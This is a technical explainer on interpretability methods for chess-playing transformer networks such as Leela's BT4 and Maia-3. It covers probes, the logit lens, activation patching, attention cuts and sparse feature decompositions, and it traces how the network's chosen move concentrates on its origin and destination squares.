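An error in BT4 suggests how such a head might work. A head in layer 10 usually draws on opposing pieces that can reach the receiving square, but in one position it gave f6 information from a black knight on d4, which can't move there. The developers guess from the attention map that the vector for f6 already recorded that some black knight and some black bishop could reach it. The head would then have drawn on any black knight or bishop that was a knight, bishop or rook move away, whether or not that piece moves that way. The knight on d4 is a bishop's move from f6, so it would have met both conditions.

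### Geometry and content

For Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues measured how GAB and the dot product divide the work. They used 30,000 random positions from online blitz games and treated the two components separately. Each component gives a receiving square a row of 64 numbers, one for every square it could draw on. They first compared rows for the same head and receiving square in different positions, then rows for different receiving squares in the same position. The average correlations were:

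| Rows compared | GAB | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Same receiving square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different receiving squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

A correlation of 1 means that two rows rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. GAB's row for h4 thus stays much the same from one position to the next but is almost uncorrelated with its row for c1. This is expected from geometry, because the squares a rook's move from h4 don't depend on where the pieces are. By contrast, the dot product within a position is highest for much the same squares for all 64 receivers, but those squares change from one position to another. It appears to pick out important pieces, while GAB determines which of them are relevant to a given square.

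Monroe and colleagues illustrate this with a white rook on c1. The dot product favours several important pieces, GAB favours squares a rook's move away, and their sum favours a pinned black knight on c5.

The correlations are averages over all heads, so individual heads may differ from the overall pattern. They also don't reflect the scale of the scores. If one component's scores varied ten times as much as the other's, that component would largely determine the final weights, but the correlations would be the same.

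A correlation of 0.770 is also consistent with GAB changing with the position. In Leela-CF, a network with GAB that Monroe and colleagues trained on Leela's games, the bias of head 11 in layer 14 covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game but only king moves late in the game. Leela-CF uses a simpler form of GAB that replaces the first step with the average of all 64 vectors. An average records the location of each piece poorly, but it can easily reflect how many pieces remain, which may be all this change requires. Monroe and colleagues likewise conclude that GAB adapts mainly to features of the whole position, such as the stage of the game. Monroe and Chalmers, by contrast, found that piece-movement heads in their 2024 network kept their patterns even after the relevant piece had left the board. That network's fixed position vectors probably explain much of this.

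### Where a head draws from and what it copies

An attention pattern shows how much weight a head gives to each square, but the head's output also depends on the values. Suppose h4 gives d4 a weight of 0.6 and g6 a weight of 0.1. If the relevant number in the value vector is 0.1 for d4 and 2 for g6, then d4 contributes 0.06 and g6 contributes 0.2, so g6 has more than three times the effect of d4 despite its smaller weight. For this reason Lin and colleagues don't directly compare their attention features, which include the values, with ordinary attention patterns.

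The pattern also doesn't show what information the value contains. A knight head in layer 10 may draw on g6 because of where g6 is, but by then the vector for g6 may hold information from other squares. In BT4, around half the heads in layer 12 draw on b2, b4 and a3, which seem arbitrary. Leela's developers suggest that these squares may store information about the whole board and pass it on. If so, a researcher who assumed that the vector for a3 described a3 would misread it.

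Even a large transfer of information between squares may not affect the chosen move, and only an intervention can test whether it does. For example, Jenner and colleagues cut selected connections in piece-movement heads, and Lin and colleagues blocked information about a bishop's reach from passing from d3 to h7.

Smolgen and GAB make some interventions harder to interpret. They compute their attention biases from all 64 vectors, so changing the vector at one square can change the attention weights between all other pairs of squares in the next layer. The move scores may then change even if no head copies anything from the altered square.

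## How to measure which square or move a layer encodes

Attention mixes information from many squares, so we can't tell what a vector encodes from its square alone. Some methods read information out of the activations, while others change the activations and measure how the move scores respond. Both can give impressive results for uninteresting reasons, the simplest being that the rules of chess already allow good guesses.

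### What the rules alone give away

At the start of a game, White has 20 legal moves. Each of the eight pawns can advance one or two squares, and each of the two knights can jump to two squares. The moves start on 10 different squares and end on 16, because a pawn and a knight can both reach a3, c3, f3 and h3.

Suppose all 20 moves are equally likely. Twelve of them go to squares that only one piece can reach, so the destination determines the origin. The other eight go to four squares that two pieces can reach, so a guess at the origin is right half the time. Someone who knows the destination can therefore name the origin correctly 12/20 + 8/20 × 1/2 = 80% of the time. Someone who knows the origin can name the destination correctly only 50% of the time, because each piece that can move has two moves. Someone who knows neither square can still guess either one correctly 10% of the time, compared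 with 1.6% for picking one of the 64 squares at random.

These figures come from arithmetic and involve no network. A layer that encoded only the destination and the current board could support 80% accuracy for origins in this position, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a layer encodes the origin separately. The figures vary between positions, and real players don't choose evenly among their moves, so a fair baseline has to use the same positions and move frequencies as the test.

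### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs many positions through the frozen network and saves the vectors after one layer. Each position also needs a label, such as the destination of the best move. In a square-token transformer, the probe can give every square y the score

score(y) = w · h_y

and turn the 64 scores into probabilities with softmax. Training adjusts w, a list of 768 numbers in Leela's case, until the correct square usually has the highest score. The researcher then measures the accuracy on new positions and repeats the procedure for every layer.

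Because the probe uses the same w for every square, it works only if something in the destination's own vector sets it apart. It therefore also tests whether the information is stored at the destination square. A probe that receives all 64 vectors at once (49,152 numbers) could find the destination even if the network stored it at another square, such as a3, but we couldn't tell from the probe's accuracy where the information was.

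One probe for the origin square and another for the destination can both do well without identifying the move. If each is right in 80% of positions, both are right together in anywhere from 60% to 80%. Even exact probabilities for every origin and every destination may not show which origin goes with which destination, as with the two rooks that could each go to d1 or e1. Supporting a claim about moves therefore requires counting how often both probes are right in the same position. The most informative positions are those where several pieces can reach the destination and each can also move elsewhere.

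*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that probes can recover the destination of the opponent's reply from Leela's activations, but changing the activations at that square has no clear direct effect on the first move. The information may be left over from an earlier step, or the value head may use it. The network may also use it in ways that a change at one square doesn't disrupt.

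### Controls for probes

A more complex probe usually reaches higher accuracy, but it may do so by learning correlations in the data instead of reading the network's representation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a blog post about the work of Jenner and colleagues, recommends checking for this with a network with random weights and a control task.

The activations of a network with random weights still contain the input in scrambled form, so training a probe on them shows how much the probe can compute itself or guess from common patterns. When Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the destination of the third move, it reached 15% accuracy on a copy of Leela with random weights and up to 92% on the trained network. Guessing a square at random would give only 1.6%, so using that as the baseline could lead one to underestimate the probe's own contribution.

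The difference between 92% and 15% shows that training made the move much easier to recover, but it doesn't quite show that the network had already singled out the move. If a trained layer only marked all squares from which a piece could give check, a probe could combine these marks with a few patterns common in chess puzzles and still be far more accurate than a probe on the random network. The baseline also depends on the positions. Sandmann and colleagues found that probes were less accurate on puzzles that the network gets wrong, but probes on a random network were also less accurate on those puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

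A control task keeps the trained network and replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. The blog post takes the idea from John Hewitt and Percy Liang. For a chess probe that answers yes or no from one square's vector, a researcher could toss a coin for each combination of square and occupant, such as "white knight on f3", and use the result as the label whenever that combination occurs. There are about 800 combinations, counting empty squares. The network has no reason to represent the coin tosses, so a probe that learns them is powerful enough to memorise labels, and its high accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence that the layer encodes them.

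Testing a probe on held-out positions guards against a simpler kind of memorising, where it learns the answers for specific positions. Jenner and colleagues trained on 70% of their puzzles and tested on the other 30%. If the positions come from ordinary games, all positions from one game should go in the same set, because successive positions are nearly identical. A probe can still use the rules about legal moves to guess answers for new positions, since the same rules apply in both sets.

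If a probe predicts that a rook will land on h4 just as accurately from the activations at b7 as from those at h4, the information isn't localised at h4.

### Bilinear probes

A linear probe scores each square alone. A bilinear probe starts from a known square x and finds the square y that stands in a certain relation to it:

P(y | x) = softmax over y of (h_y · UᵀV · h_x + c)

U and V are learned 32 × 768 matrices. V turns the vector of x into 32 numbers, and U does the same for y. The score is the dot product of the two resulting vectors plus a constant c. If c is the same for every square, it doesn't affect the probabilities.

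The formula closely resembles the one for attention scores because Jenner and colleagues designed the probe after an attention head in layer 12. In many puzzles, that head gives the destination of the first move a lot of information from the destination of the third. Their probe works in two steps:

1. Start from the first move's destination, which the network's output supplies, and predict the third move's destination.
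2. Start from the predicted third destination and use another pair of tables to predict the third origin.

In the running example, the first step should lead from g6 to h4 and the second from h4 to d4. A researcher trains the two steps separately, starting the second from the correct square, h4. In testing, the second step starts from the square the first one predicted, so an error in the first usually carries over to the second. For puzzles that the network gets wrong, Sandmann and colleagues had to supply the correct first destination, because the network's top move would have given the wrong starting square.

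The probe has about 49,000 weights for each step, while a single unrestricted 768 × 768 table would have about 590,000. Jenner and colleagues found that tables with more or fewer than 32 rows worked about equally well, so the result doesn't depend on the probe's exact size.

Knowing one square can inflate the accuracy of the second step, because that square helps identify the other. If the destination is h4, only one rook may be able to reach it, so the second step can find the starting square, d4, from the positions of the pieces alone. The right baseline for this step is the accuracy of a guesser who knows h4 and the legal moves on the board after the first two moves. In the opening position, a guesser with the equivalent information was right 80% of the time.

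### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the network's own policy head to the 64 vectors after a middle layer, as if the network ended there. This gives a probability for every legal move without training a classifier.

In many transformers, each component normalises only its own input, and the residual stream is a plain sum. To apply the lens, a researcher stops the sum early, then applies the final normalisation and the output head. This is equivalent to setting everything that the later components would add to zero. Leela instead normalises the residual stream itself, twice per layer:

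LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries. The learned scales γ and biases β have one value for each entry, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

If layers are numbered from 0, the vector after layer 9 would normally pass through ten more normalisations before it reaches the policy head. Skipping them could distort the result, because the policy head was trained on vectors that had passed through them. Suppose γ is 0.8 for one number in the vector and 1 for another in all ten normalisations. Ignoring the subtraction of μ, the first number would shrink to about 11% of its former size relative to the second.

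Sandmann and colleagues therefore adapted the lens as follows:

1. Run the network normally up to the chosen layer.
2. In every later layer, set the outputs of attention and of the small network to zero.
3. Keep the later normalisations and their scales γ, but compute μ and σ afresh from the vector that now passes through.
4. Set the later biases β to zero.
5. Apply the unchanged policy head to all 64 vectors.

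The later layers also multiply the old vector by the constant α, but this now makes no difference because σ grows by the same factor. Dropping β removes constants that later layers would add in every position. These constants might be general preferences learned in training, or they might convert one layer's format into the next layer's. Sandmann and colleagues describe separating these two roles as an open problem. The choice matters little here, because keeping the constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

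A wrong move from the lens is weak evidence that a layer lacks the right one. The layer may store the move in a format that the policy head can't use, or at squares other than the move's own. A right move is better evidence, but the lens always ranks some legal move first, even if the vectors are meaningless. With 30 legal moves, a random ranking puts the correct move first 3.3% of the time. If fifteen layers produced independent random rankings, at least one would put it first in 40% of positions. Real layers aren't independent, so the actual rate may differ, but a count of moves found "at some layer" still needs further checks. Sandmann and colleagues had each layer play games and also tested by intervention whether the network was using later moves.

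Other versions of the lens train an extra conversion for each layer so that its output matches the final layer's. This can correct for differences in format between layers. But the training penalises every disagreement with the final layer, including those a researcher may be looking for.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information at a square. It compares a puzzle with a slightly altered version in which the best move no longer works:

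1. Run the original position and record the log odds of the best move.
2. Run the altered position and save every activation.
3. Run the original again, but after one layer replace one square's vector with the saved vector from the altered position.
4. Let the remaining layers run and record how far the log odds have fallen.

Leela has 64 squares and 15 layers, so a complete map of one puzzle takes 960 such replacements. A large fall means the replaced vector held information that the network needed and that differs between the two positions. The blog post also describes the reverse experiment, which puts one original vector into the run on the altered position. If this restores the best move, that vector was sufficient by itself. Jenner and colleagues tested only whether vectors were necessary.

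The method can't detect information that is the same in both runs. If both vectors at d4 encode "own rook", swapping them doesn't change that information, even if the network depends on it heavily. The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. Jenner and colleagues suggest that swapping vectors at the squares of the opponent's reply may have little effect because hiding the best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. A small effect at those squares therefore doesn't rule out that the network computed the reply.

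### Building the altered positions

A crude alteration, such as adding a pawn that attacks the knight's destination, would affect many parts of the network at once, so patching would reveal little about later moves. Jenner and colleagues wanted alterations that ruin the best move for a reason that is hard to notice, so they used a second, much weaker network as a filter. It has about 390,000 parameters, less than half a percent as many as the Leela network they studied.

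For each puzzle, a program tries three kinds of change, one at a time. It adds a pawn of either colour to an empty square, removes a pawn, or moves a piece other than a pawn to an empty square. After removing illegal positions, this typically leaves a few hundred candidates. A candidate has to pass three tests:

- The strong network's probability for the original best move must fall below 10%.
- The weak network's log odds for that move may fall by at most 0.2, for instance from 50% to 45%.
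- The strong network's estimate of its winning chances minus its losing chances may rise by at most 0.1.

The last test removes positions where the old move is still good but a new one is much better. From the remaining candidates, the program picks the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities least overall. In the running example, the chosen change affects h6, which none of the three moves uses.

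These filters favour tactical details that only the strong network takes into account. They don't use its internal activations, so they can't directly favour h4 over other squares. But the results apply to this type of position, and the same squares might matter less in a quiet game.

Sandmann and colleagues had to change the first test because their network already gave the correct move a low probability. They required the altered position to lower that move's log odds by at least 1 and to be worse than the original. Their network also uses earlier boards, which an altered position doesn't have, so they combined the altered board with the original history, although no legal move connects the two. Two other ways of handling the history gave similar results.

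### Reading the size of an effect

The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). They also equal the move's score minus the logarithm of the sum of e^score over all other legal moves. If an intervention lowers only that move's score by 1.88, its log odds therefore fall by exactly 1.88, whatever its starting probability. The effect on the probability does depend on where it starts:

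| Fall in log odds | From 90% | From 50% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 84% | 37% | 6.0% |
| 1.50 | 67% | 18% | 2.4% |
| 1.88 | 58% | 13% | 1.7% |

Jenner and colleagues measured an average fall of 1.88 when they patched the third move's destination after layer 10, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Their error of ±0.04 is the uncertainty of the average over thousands of puzzles. Individual puzzles can differ far more, so the average could come from moderate effects in every puzzle or very large effects in some.

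Some large effects follow from the set-up. The altered square must matter in early layers because the two inputs differ there, and the destination of the first move must matter in late layers because the policy head uses its vector. To compare against squares where neither reason applies, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle and averaged these maxima, which gave 0.55 for layer 10. This control is strict because it compares one square chosen in advance with whichever of the 61 had the largest effect.

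Sandmann and colleagues also tested each puzzle individually. They counted the third move as important to the network only if patching its destination square had a larger effect than 95% of patches at random squares. The third move passed this test in 85.9% of their puzzles, whereas a random square would pass about 5% of the time.

A square with two roles, such as g6 in the running example, can distort the comparison. Cruz sorts puzzles by which moves share a destination, giving each new destination the next number. The running example is a "112" puzzle because its first two moves go to the same square and its third goes to another. In a "123" puzzle, all three moves have different destinations. Sandmann and colleagues instead excluded puzzles where the altered square was also a destination or where a later move went to the first move's destination.

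The labels in Cruz ignore origin squares because patching those squares showed negligible effects. The labels would be too coarse for a study of origins. If the same piece makes the first and third moves, the destination of the first move is also the origin of the third, even in a puzzle labeled "123".

### Cutting a single attention weight

Patching can show that the network needs information at h4, but not where that information goes next. To find out, researchers can block one connection by setting one of a head's 4,096 attention weights to zero, which stops the head from copying anything between that pair of squares in that direction. They have to do this after the softmax, because a score of zero before the softmax would still count as e^0 = 1 and let information through.

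Jenner and colleagues first patched the output of each of the 360 heads and found that one, head 12 in layer 12, had an unusually large effect. In this head, the weight with which the first move's destination square attends to the third move's was often high, and in 29.8% of puzzles it was the highest of the head's 4,096 weights. To test whether the copied information matters, they set this weight to zero and measured the log odds. As a control, they kept this weight and set the other 4,095 to zero. If removing this one weight does more damage than removing all the others, general disruption can't explain the damage.

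Sandmann and colleagues added a control of the same size. They used puzzles where the next-to-last layer, read with the logit lens, still ranks the correct move first. Cutting the weight between the two destinations removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Cutting all the other weights did so in 9.8%, and cutting only the highest of the others in 5.8%. Cutting these other weights had some effect because the correct move was often only narrowly ahead, so the baseline for the 29.9% is above zero.

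Another head may carry a copy of the information. When Sandmann and colleagues also cut the corresponding weight in a head of layer 13, the figure rose from 29.9% to 44.4%. They treat such numbers as lower bounds because other routes may remain.

To study what the network computes from a future move, Jenner and colleagues cut many weights at once. In the running example, they would stop all rook heads from copying information out of h4, except to d4, where the rook starts. This exception preserves the connection between the move's two squares, so the cuts block only the computation of what a rook on h4 would do next. As controls, they make the same cuts in heads for other pieces, or at a random square. Smaller effects from these controls would show that the result depends on cutting the right piece's heads at the right square.

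### Breaking activations into sparse features

A researcher using a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for. Sparse decomposition instead breaks a component's computation into many small parts, which the researcher interprets afterwards. To do this in BT4, Lin and colleagues trained one kind of replacement for the small networks that process each square separately and another for attention.

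A transcoder imitates the small network at one square:

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x contains the 1,024 numbers that enter the small network, and W_E turns them into 16,384 feature activations. TopK keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. W_D and b_D use those 30 to compute ŷ, a reconstruction of the small network's output. Training makes ŷ as close as possible to the true output, and the limit of 30 encourages each feature to have a specific meaning.

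Low-rank sparse attention does the same for information that moves between squares. Each feature has its own attention weights A and reduces the content of each square to one number:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij × (w_V · x_j)

The term for j = d3 shows how much d3 contributes to the feature's activity at i = h7. Unlike an attention weight, it also reflects what the feature copies from d3.

To interpret a feature, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it is most active, proposed a rule and tested it. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule. Recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active. The destination feature in layer 14 has a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 78.7%. A feature for the origin has a precision of 88.0% but a recall of only 1.7%, possibly because the decomposition divided BT4's encoding of origins among many features,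 each for a narrower situation. Precision should also be compared with the share of all squares that fit the rule. One feature is active only on squares of the same colour as the player's king, but half the board fits that rule.

To test whether a feature affects the move, Lin and colleagues add a multiple of its contribution to the residual stream. A multiple of −1 removes the feature. They report changes in probability, which have to be converted to log odds before comparison with the patching results. For instance, when they made h7 appear defended, the mating move's probability fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, or by 1.37 in log odds.

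Redundancy is a problem here too, because three features in different layers transmit to h7 the fact that White's bishop on d3 covers it. Blocking all three connections lowered the mating move's probability only from 28.75% to 23.35%, while subtracting twice the features' contributions lowered it to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues justify the stronger intervention by showing that the three features point in similar directions, so an extra subtraction can also remove other copies of the same information. But it may also push the activations into a state that never occurs in play, so the 0.7% is weaker evidence of how much the network normally relies on the bishop.

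The same removals give a measure of how far a layer concentrates its influence on the move's own squares:

ratio = (E_origin + E_destination) / Σ_s E_s

E_s adds up the sizes of the effects of all features at square s on the move's probability. If all squares mattered equally, the ratio would be 2/64, or 3.1%. A ratio near 1 means that almost all the influence comes from the two squares, though one of them could supply nearly all of it. The policy head's design should produce a high ratio in the last layer, although features at other squares can still affect the probability by changing the scores of competing moves.

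All these results depend on how well the features reproduce the original network. Lin and colleagues report that their replacements account for more than 60% of the variance in every component's output, with lower values for attention in the middle layers. The unexplained variance could contain information about a move's squares that no feature captures.

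## How the chosen move gathers on its origin and destination squares

In the last layer of BT4, the features that most affect the network's preferred move lie almost entirely on that move's origin and destination squares. In earlier layers, they are spread over more of the board. Lin and colleagues measured this change in 1,000 random positions, and it is direct evidence of where a transformer with one token per square represents its preferred move.

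### From the whole board to two squares

In each of 15 layers, the decomposition of BT4 has 30 active features per square for attention and another 30 for the small network. Across all 64 squares, that makes 57,600 active features for a single position. Lin and colleagues remove features one at a time and record how much the probability of the top move changes. They call the features with the largest effects significant. For each layer, they then add up the sizes of these effects at every square.

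Entropy summarises how widely the effects spread:

H = −Σ_s p_s ln p_s

where p_s is the share of the total effect at square s. If all 64 squares had equal shares, H would be ln 64, or 4.16. If two squares had half each, it would be ln 2, or 0.69. In BT4, entropy tends to fall from the early layers to the late ones, so the effects concentrate on fewer squares.

Entropy doesn't show which squares those are, so Lin and colleagues divide the effects at the move's origin and destination squares by the effects on the whole board. This ratio rises with depth and comes close to 1 in layer 14, the last layer (counting from 0). It also rises when they include all active features, so the trend doesn't come only from how they selected the significant ones.

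Some concentration on the origin and destination squares requires no computation. A queen move from h3 to h7 is possible only if a queen is on h3, so removing the layer 0 feature that marks this queen should already affect the move. The ratio's rise across layers is therefore more informative than its value in any single layer.

A value near 1 is also higher than the from-to head's formula alone would suggest. Suppose only two moves are likely and they share no squares. Their relative probability depends on the difference between their scores, so lowering one score by a point has the same effect as raising the other by a point. Features on the other move's squares could then matter as much as those on the preferred move's own squares, which would give a value of about one half. The higher value suggests that features on the preferred move's squares have larger effects on the scores, or that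 competing moves often share one of its squares. Keeping only the most influential features may also raise the value.

### Features for the origin and the destination

The ratio combines the two squares, so it can't show whether both of them matter. Individual features give some information about this. In layer 14, Lin and colleagues found one feature for the destination of BT4's top move and another for its origin. The table converts their precision and recall into counts for 10,000 positions, each with one top move:

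| Feature | Precision | Recall | Correct squares marked | Correct squares missed | Wrong squares marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 99.2% | 78.7% | 7,870 | 2,130 | about 63 |
| Origin | 88.0% | 1.7% | 170 | 9,830 | about 23 |

A feature active on random squares would have a precision of 1.6%, so both features are highly selective. They differ in how many positions they cover.

BT4 may represent the origin in more than 1.7% of positions even though the recall is only 1.7%, because the decomposition may have split this representation among many narrower features, as Lin and colleagues suggest. One feature might mark the origin of a knight move that gives check, while another marks a rook that has to leave an attacked square. If each had a recall of 1.7% and they never overlapped, 59 such features would cover every origin. But Lin and colleagues list only some of the features,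 so the list doesn't show whether the other origin features exist.

Their threshold also lowers recall. They count a feature as active on a square only if its activity there exceeds 10% of its maximum, so an origin square with weaker activity counts as missed.

Alternatively, attention or an earlier layer may have already added the origin, so BT4's last small network doesn't need to add it again. Both features come from decomposing that small network and describe only what it adds to each square's vector. A probe on the complete vector would better test whether the origin is recoverable. To test the splitting explanation, researchers could collect candidate origin features and count how often at least one is active on the right square.

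The figures do show that BT4 has a general marker for the destination. For the origin, they establish only that a narrow marker exists.

The square vectors in layer 14 also contain information that isn't about any particular move. One feature tends to be active on every square when the network's estimate of the player's prospects is above 0.8, and another when the estimate is below −0.8. This is probably because the value head uses the vectors of all 64 squares.

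### Possible moves in the middle layers

Before the network selects a move, its features can mark squares that pieces could move to. In BT4, a feature in layer 5 marks squares that the player's knight can reach (100% precision, 61.3% recall), and one in layer 8 does the same for bishops (98.7% precision, 85.8% recall). A feature in layer 13 marks squares where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate (64.5% precision, 75.2% recall).

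These examples suggest a progression from where a piece can go, to what it would achieve there, to the chosen destination. But Lin and colleagues chose which features to list, and the order isn't strict. A feature in layer 1 already marks squares where the opposing queen threatens mate, though with a recall of only 10%.

Monroe and colleagues found comparable features in an earlier checkpoint of Maia-3. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which uses features from one layer to reconstruct the output of the small networks in that layer and later ones. It covers layers 3 and 4 of the network's eight, again counting from 0. They chose these layers because they had limited computing power and preliminary tests suggested that middle layers were the easiest to interpret.

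The researchers labeled the first 20 features in each layer. For each feature, they looked at the positions in online blitz games where it was most active, noted which square it was active on, and described what the examples had in common. The numbering is arbitrary, so these are roughly a random sample of the transcoder's 8,192 features.

One feature in layer 3 marks squares that the player's knight could move to with check. Another marks squares where a pawn could advance to attack an opposing bishop. In all, four of the 20 labels for layer 3 describe, at least in part, a square that one of the player's pieces could move to. Many of the others describe pieces already in place, such as an opposing knight that one bishop attacks and another defends. Monroe and colleagues couldn't interpret two of the 20 and marked several in layer 4 as unclear.

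The knight-check feature marks a possible destination, whether or not the player moves there, so by the middle of the network a square's vector can contain information about what a move to that square would achieve. Monroe and colleagues didn't test whether Maia-3 uses these features to choose a move.

Their labels are also less certain than those for BT4, because a feature's strongest activations may fit a description better than its weaker ones do. When Lin and colleagues tested their labels for six tactical features against explicit rules, five had a precision between 64.5% and 83.5%. The same kind of test might give similar figures for the knight-check feature.

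### A queen capture on h7

The mating capture by White's queen from h3 to h7 shows how information from elsewhere on the board reaches a move's squares. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture from f6 to g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. The failure is unusual, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles from the chess site Lichess.

Lin and colleagues traced each of the three moves through what they call a reasoning pathway:

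1. Remove every active feature in turn and keep the 200 that most affect the move's probability.
2. For each pair of these features in different layers, remove the earlier one and measure how much the later one changes.
3. Connect the two if the later feature changes by more than 10% of its original activity.

The queen is safe on h7 because the bishop on d3 protects it. The policy head doesn't use the vector at d3 to score the capture, so information about the bishop has to reach h3 or h7. The pathway contains three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking all three connections lowers the capture's log odds by only 0.28, while subtracting twice the features' contributions lowers them by 4.05.

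Blocking might have a small effect because BT4's input gives every square some information about the pieces on the whole board. The vector at h7 could therefore contain the bishop's location from the start, and a later layer could compute from this that the bishop covers h7. Lin and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They attribute the small effect to features in different layers duplicating each other. The similarity between the three features' directions ranges from 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random pairs average 0.17.

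The stronger intervention is harder to judge. Lin and colleagues varied the strength of single features in 100 positions and found that the move's probability changed almost in proportion, even when they subtracted twice a feature's contribution. This makes it less likely that doubling the subtraction breaks the network in some unrelated way. But they varied only one feature at a time in that test, and in this experiment they changed three features that point in nearly the same direction.

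*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* gives another reason for caution. It studies a 270-million-parameter transformer from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. A probe found a direction in its activations for pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing their king. Shifting the activations along this direction changed the network's evaluation of the position, but an equally large shift along a direction for a broader pattern, a king in line with a bishop, rook or queen, changed it more. The recommended move rarely changed. A similar control for the bishop would subtract a vector of the same size, but in an unrelated direction, at h7.

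When Lin and colleagues made the destination square, h7, appear defended by the black rook, three features at h7 in layer 1 fell to zero. So did a feature at h7 in layer 8 that marks a target for the queen. In layer 13, the feature for a mating square fell by 31.5% but stayed partly active, so it must also depend on other information. BT4 thus seems to assess the capture at h7 over many layers.

A square that belongs to none of the three moves can have an even larger effect. White has a pawn on g2. Lin and colleagues first removed this pawn from the board, then put it back and removed only the layer 0 feature that marks it. The table shows each move's score, with its probability in brackets:

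| Move | Original position | Without the pawn | Without the pawn's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 (28.8%) | 3.59 (91.7%) | 3.53 (90.6%) |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 (35.8%) | −2.29 (0.26%) | −0.79 (1.20%) |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 (26.1%) | −1.42 (0.61%) | −2.24 (0.28%) |

Removing the feature at g2 raises the mating move's score by 1.49 and lowers the other two moves' scores by 3.05 and 4.19. The policy head doesn't use g2 to compute any of these scores, so later layers must carry the feature's effect to the squares of the three moves.

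Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defence. In their account, removing the pawn feature makes the network treat the queen on h3 as unprotected and g7 as open to a rook attack. They tested the first part by weakening a feature for queen exchanges at h3, which raised the mating move's probability by 3.62 percentage points. They tested the second by copying a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7, which lowered the pawn capture's probability from 35.78% to 32.58%. The explanation covers only a small part of the effect of removing the pawn feature, because these changes are much smaller than the ones in the table. Weakening the queen-exchange feature also made the queen capture on d7 more likely, whereas removing the pawn feature nearly eliminated it.

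BT4's response may also be partly sound. A pawn on g2 protects a queen on h3, so removing the pawn makes it riskier to leave the queen there. That would be a good reason to lower the score of the pawn capture on g7, but it doesn't explain why BT4 doesn't give an immediate mate the highest score while the pawn is there.

In another position, the relevant information reaches the move's destination only in the last layer. Black threatens mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to defend against it. A feature in layer 13 records in h7's vector that the knight can defend that square. Another feature in layer 14 then carries this information from h7 to the knight's destination. This matches the ratio, which comes close to 1 only at the end, but it is again a single example.

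### How separate the candidate moves are

If information about a move gathers on its squares, moves on different squares should depend on different features. Lin and colleagues tested this with BT4's two most probable moves in each position. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of shared features, calculated from this overlap.

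| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Top move ahead by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top move ahead by at most 20 percentage points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves from the same origin | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The two moves share more features than chance would produce, but most of their important features differ. This may depend on how the features are counted, because the paper's notation treats the same feature on two squares as two items. If the overlap measure does too, the destination feature at h7 and the same feature at d7 count as different, even though they do the same job. Low overlap would then show that the moves use different squares, but not that BT4 evaluates them differently.

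Moves with the same origin share nearly twice as many features as the average pair of moves. This makes sense because the head combines one origin vector with two destination vectors. The overlap suggests that the origin square contributes a fair number of important features, despite the low recall of the one origin feature in layer 14. Lin and colleagues don't report a matching figure for moves with the same destination, so we can't tell from this comparison which square contributes more.

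Cohesion and coupling measure how strongly the features affect one another. Cohesion is the average relative change in a later feature when an earlier feature of the same move is removed. Coupling is the same average for features of different moves. When the top move is far ahead, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%. Cohesion is also higher than coupling in the other groups of positions.

Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that BT4 works on candidate moves in parallel, but shared location may explain part of the difference. Removing a feature at h7 changes h7's vector, which directly affects later features at h7, while a feature at d7 changes only if attention carries the change there. Relative changes can also exaggerate an effect, since a weak feature that goes from 0.1 to 0.2 has changed by 100%. The two measures support the idea that information about each move stays mostly on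 that move's squares, but they are weaker evidence that BT4 has a separate line of reasoning for each move.

### Why the destination seems to matter more

Patching experiments on the older Leela network also show the move gathering on its squares, but mostly on its destination. In their running example, Jenner and colleagues found that in early layers the effects are largest at h6, where the two boards differ. In middle layers the third move's destination becomes important, and in late layers the first move's destination, g6, dominates. Averages over 22,500 puzzles follow the same order. Jenner writes in a post about the work that the first move's destination was expected to matter in late layers because of Leela's architecture.

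By the same argument, the first move's origin should also show a large effect, since the policy head uses that square's vector too. Jenner and colleagues found no such effect and write that they are not certain why. Their control is the largest effect among the 61 other squares. Those squares normally include the origin, so 0.55 in log odds is a rough upper limit on the origin's average effect in layer 10.

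The choice of altered positions may explain this, since patching detects only information that differs between the two boards. In the altered version of the running example, the knight can still jump to g6 from the same square, but the sacrifice no longer works. If Leela stores at g6 whether the sacrifice works, patching g6 will have a large effect. Patching the knight's origin square could have almost no effect even if the vector there is just as necessary, because that vector is nearly the same in both runs.

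Another possible explanation is that the destination usually narrows down the move more than the origin does, as in the opening position. If only one piece can reach a square, a high score for that square is enough to select the move. Training could therefore lead the network to distinguish good moves from bad ones mostly in the destination vectors, which the from-to head allows.

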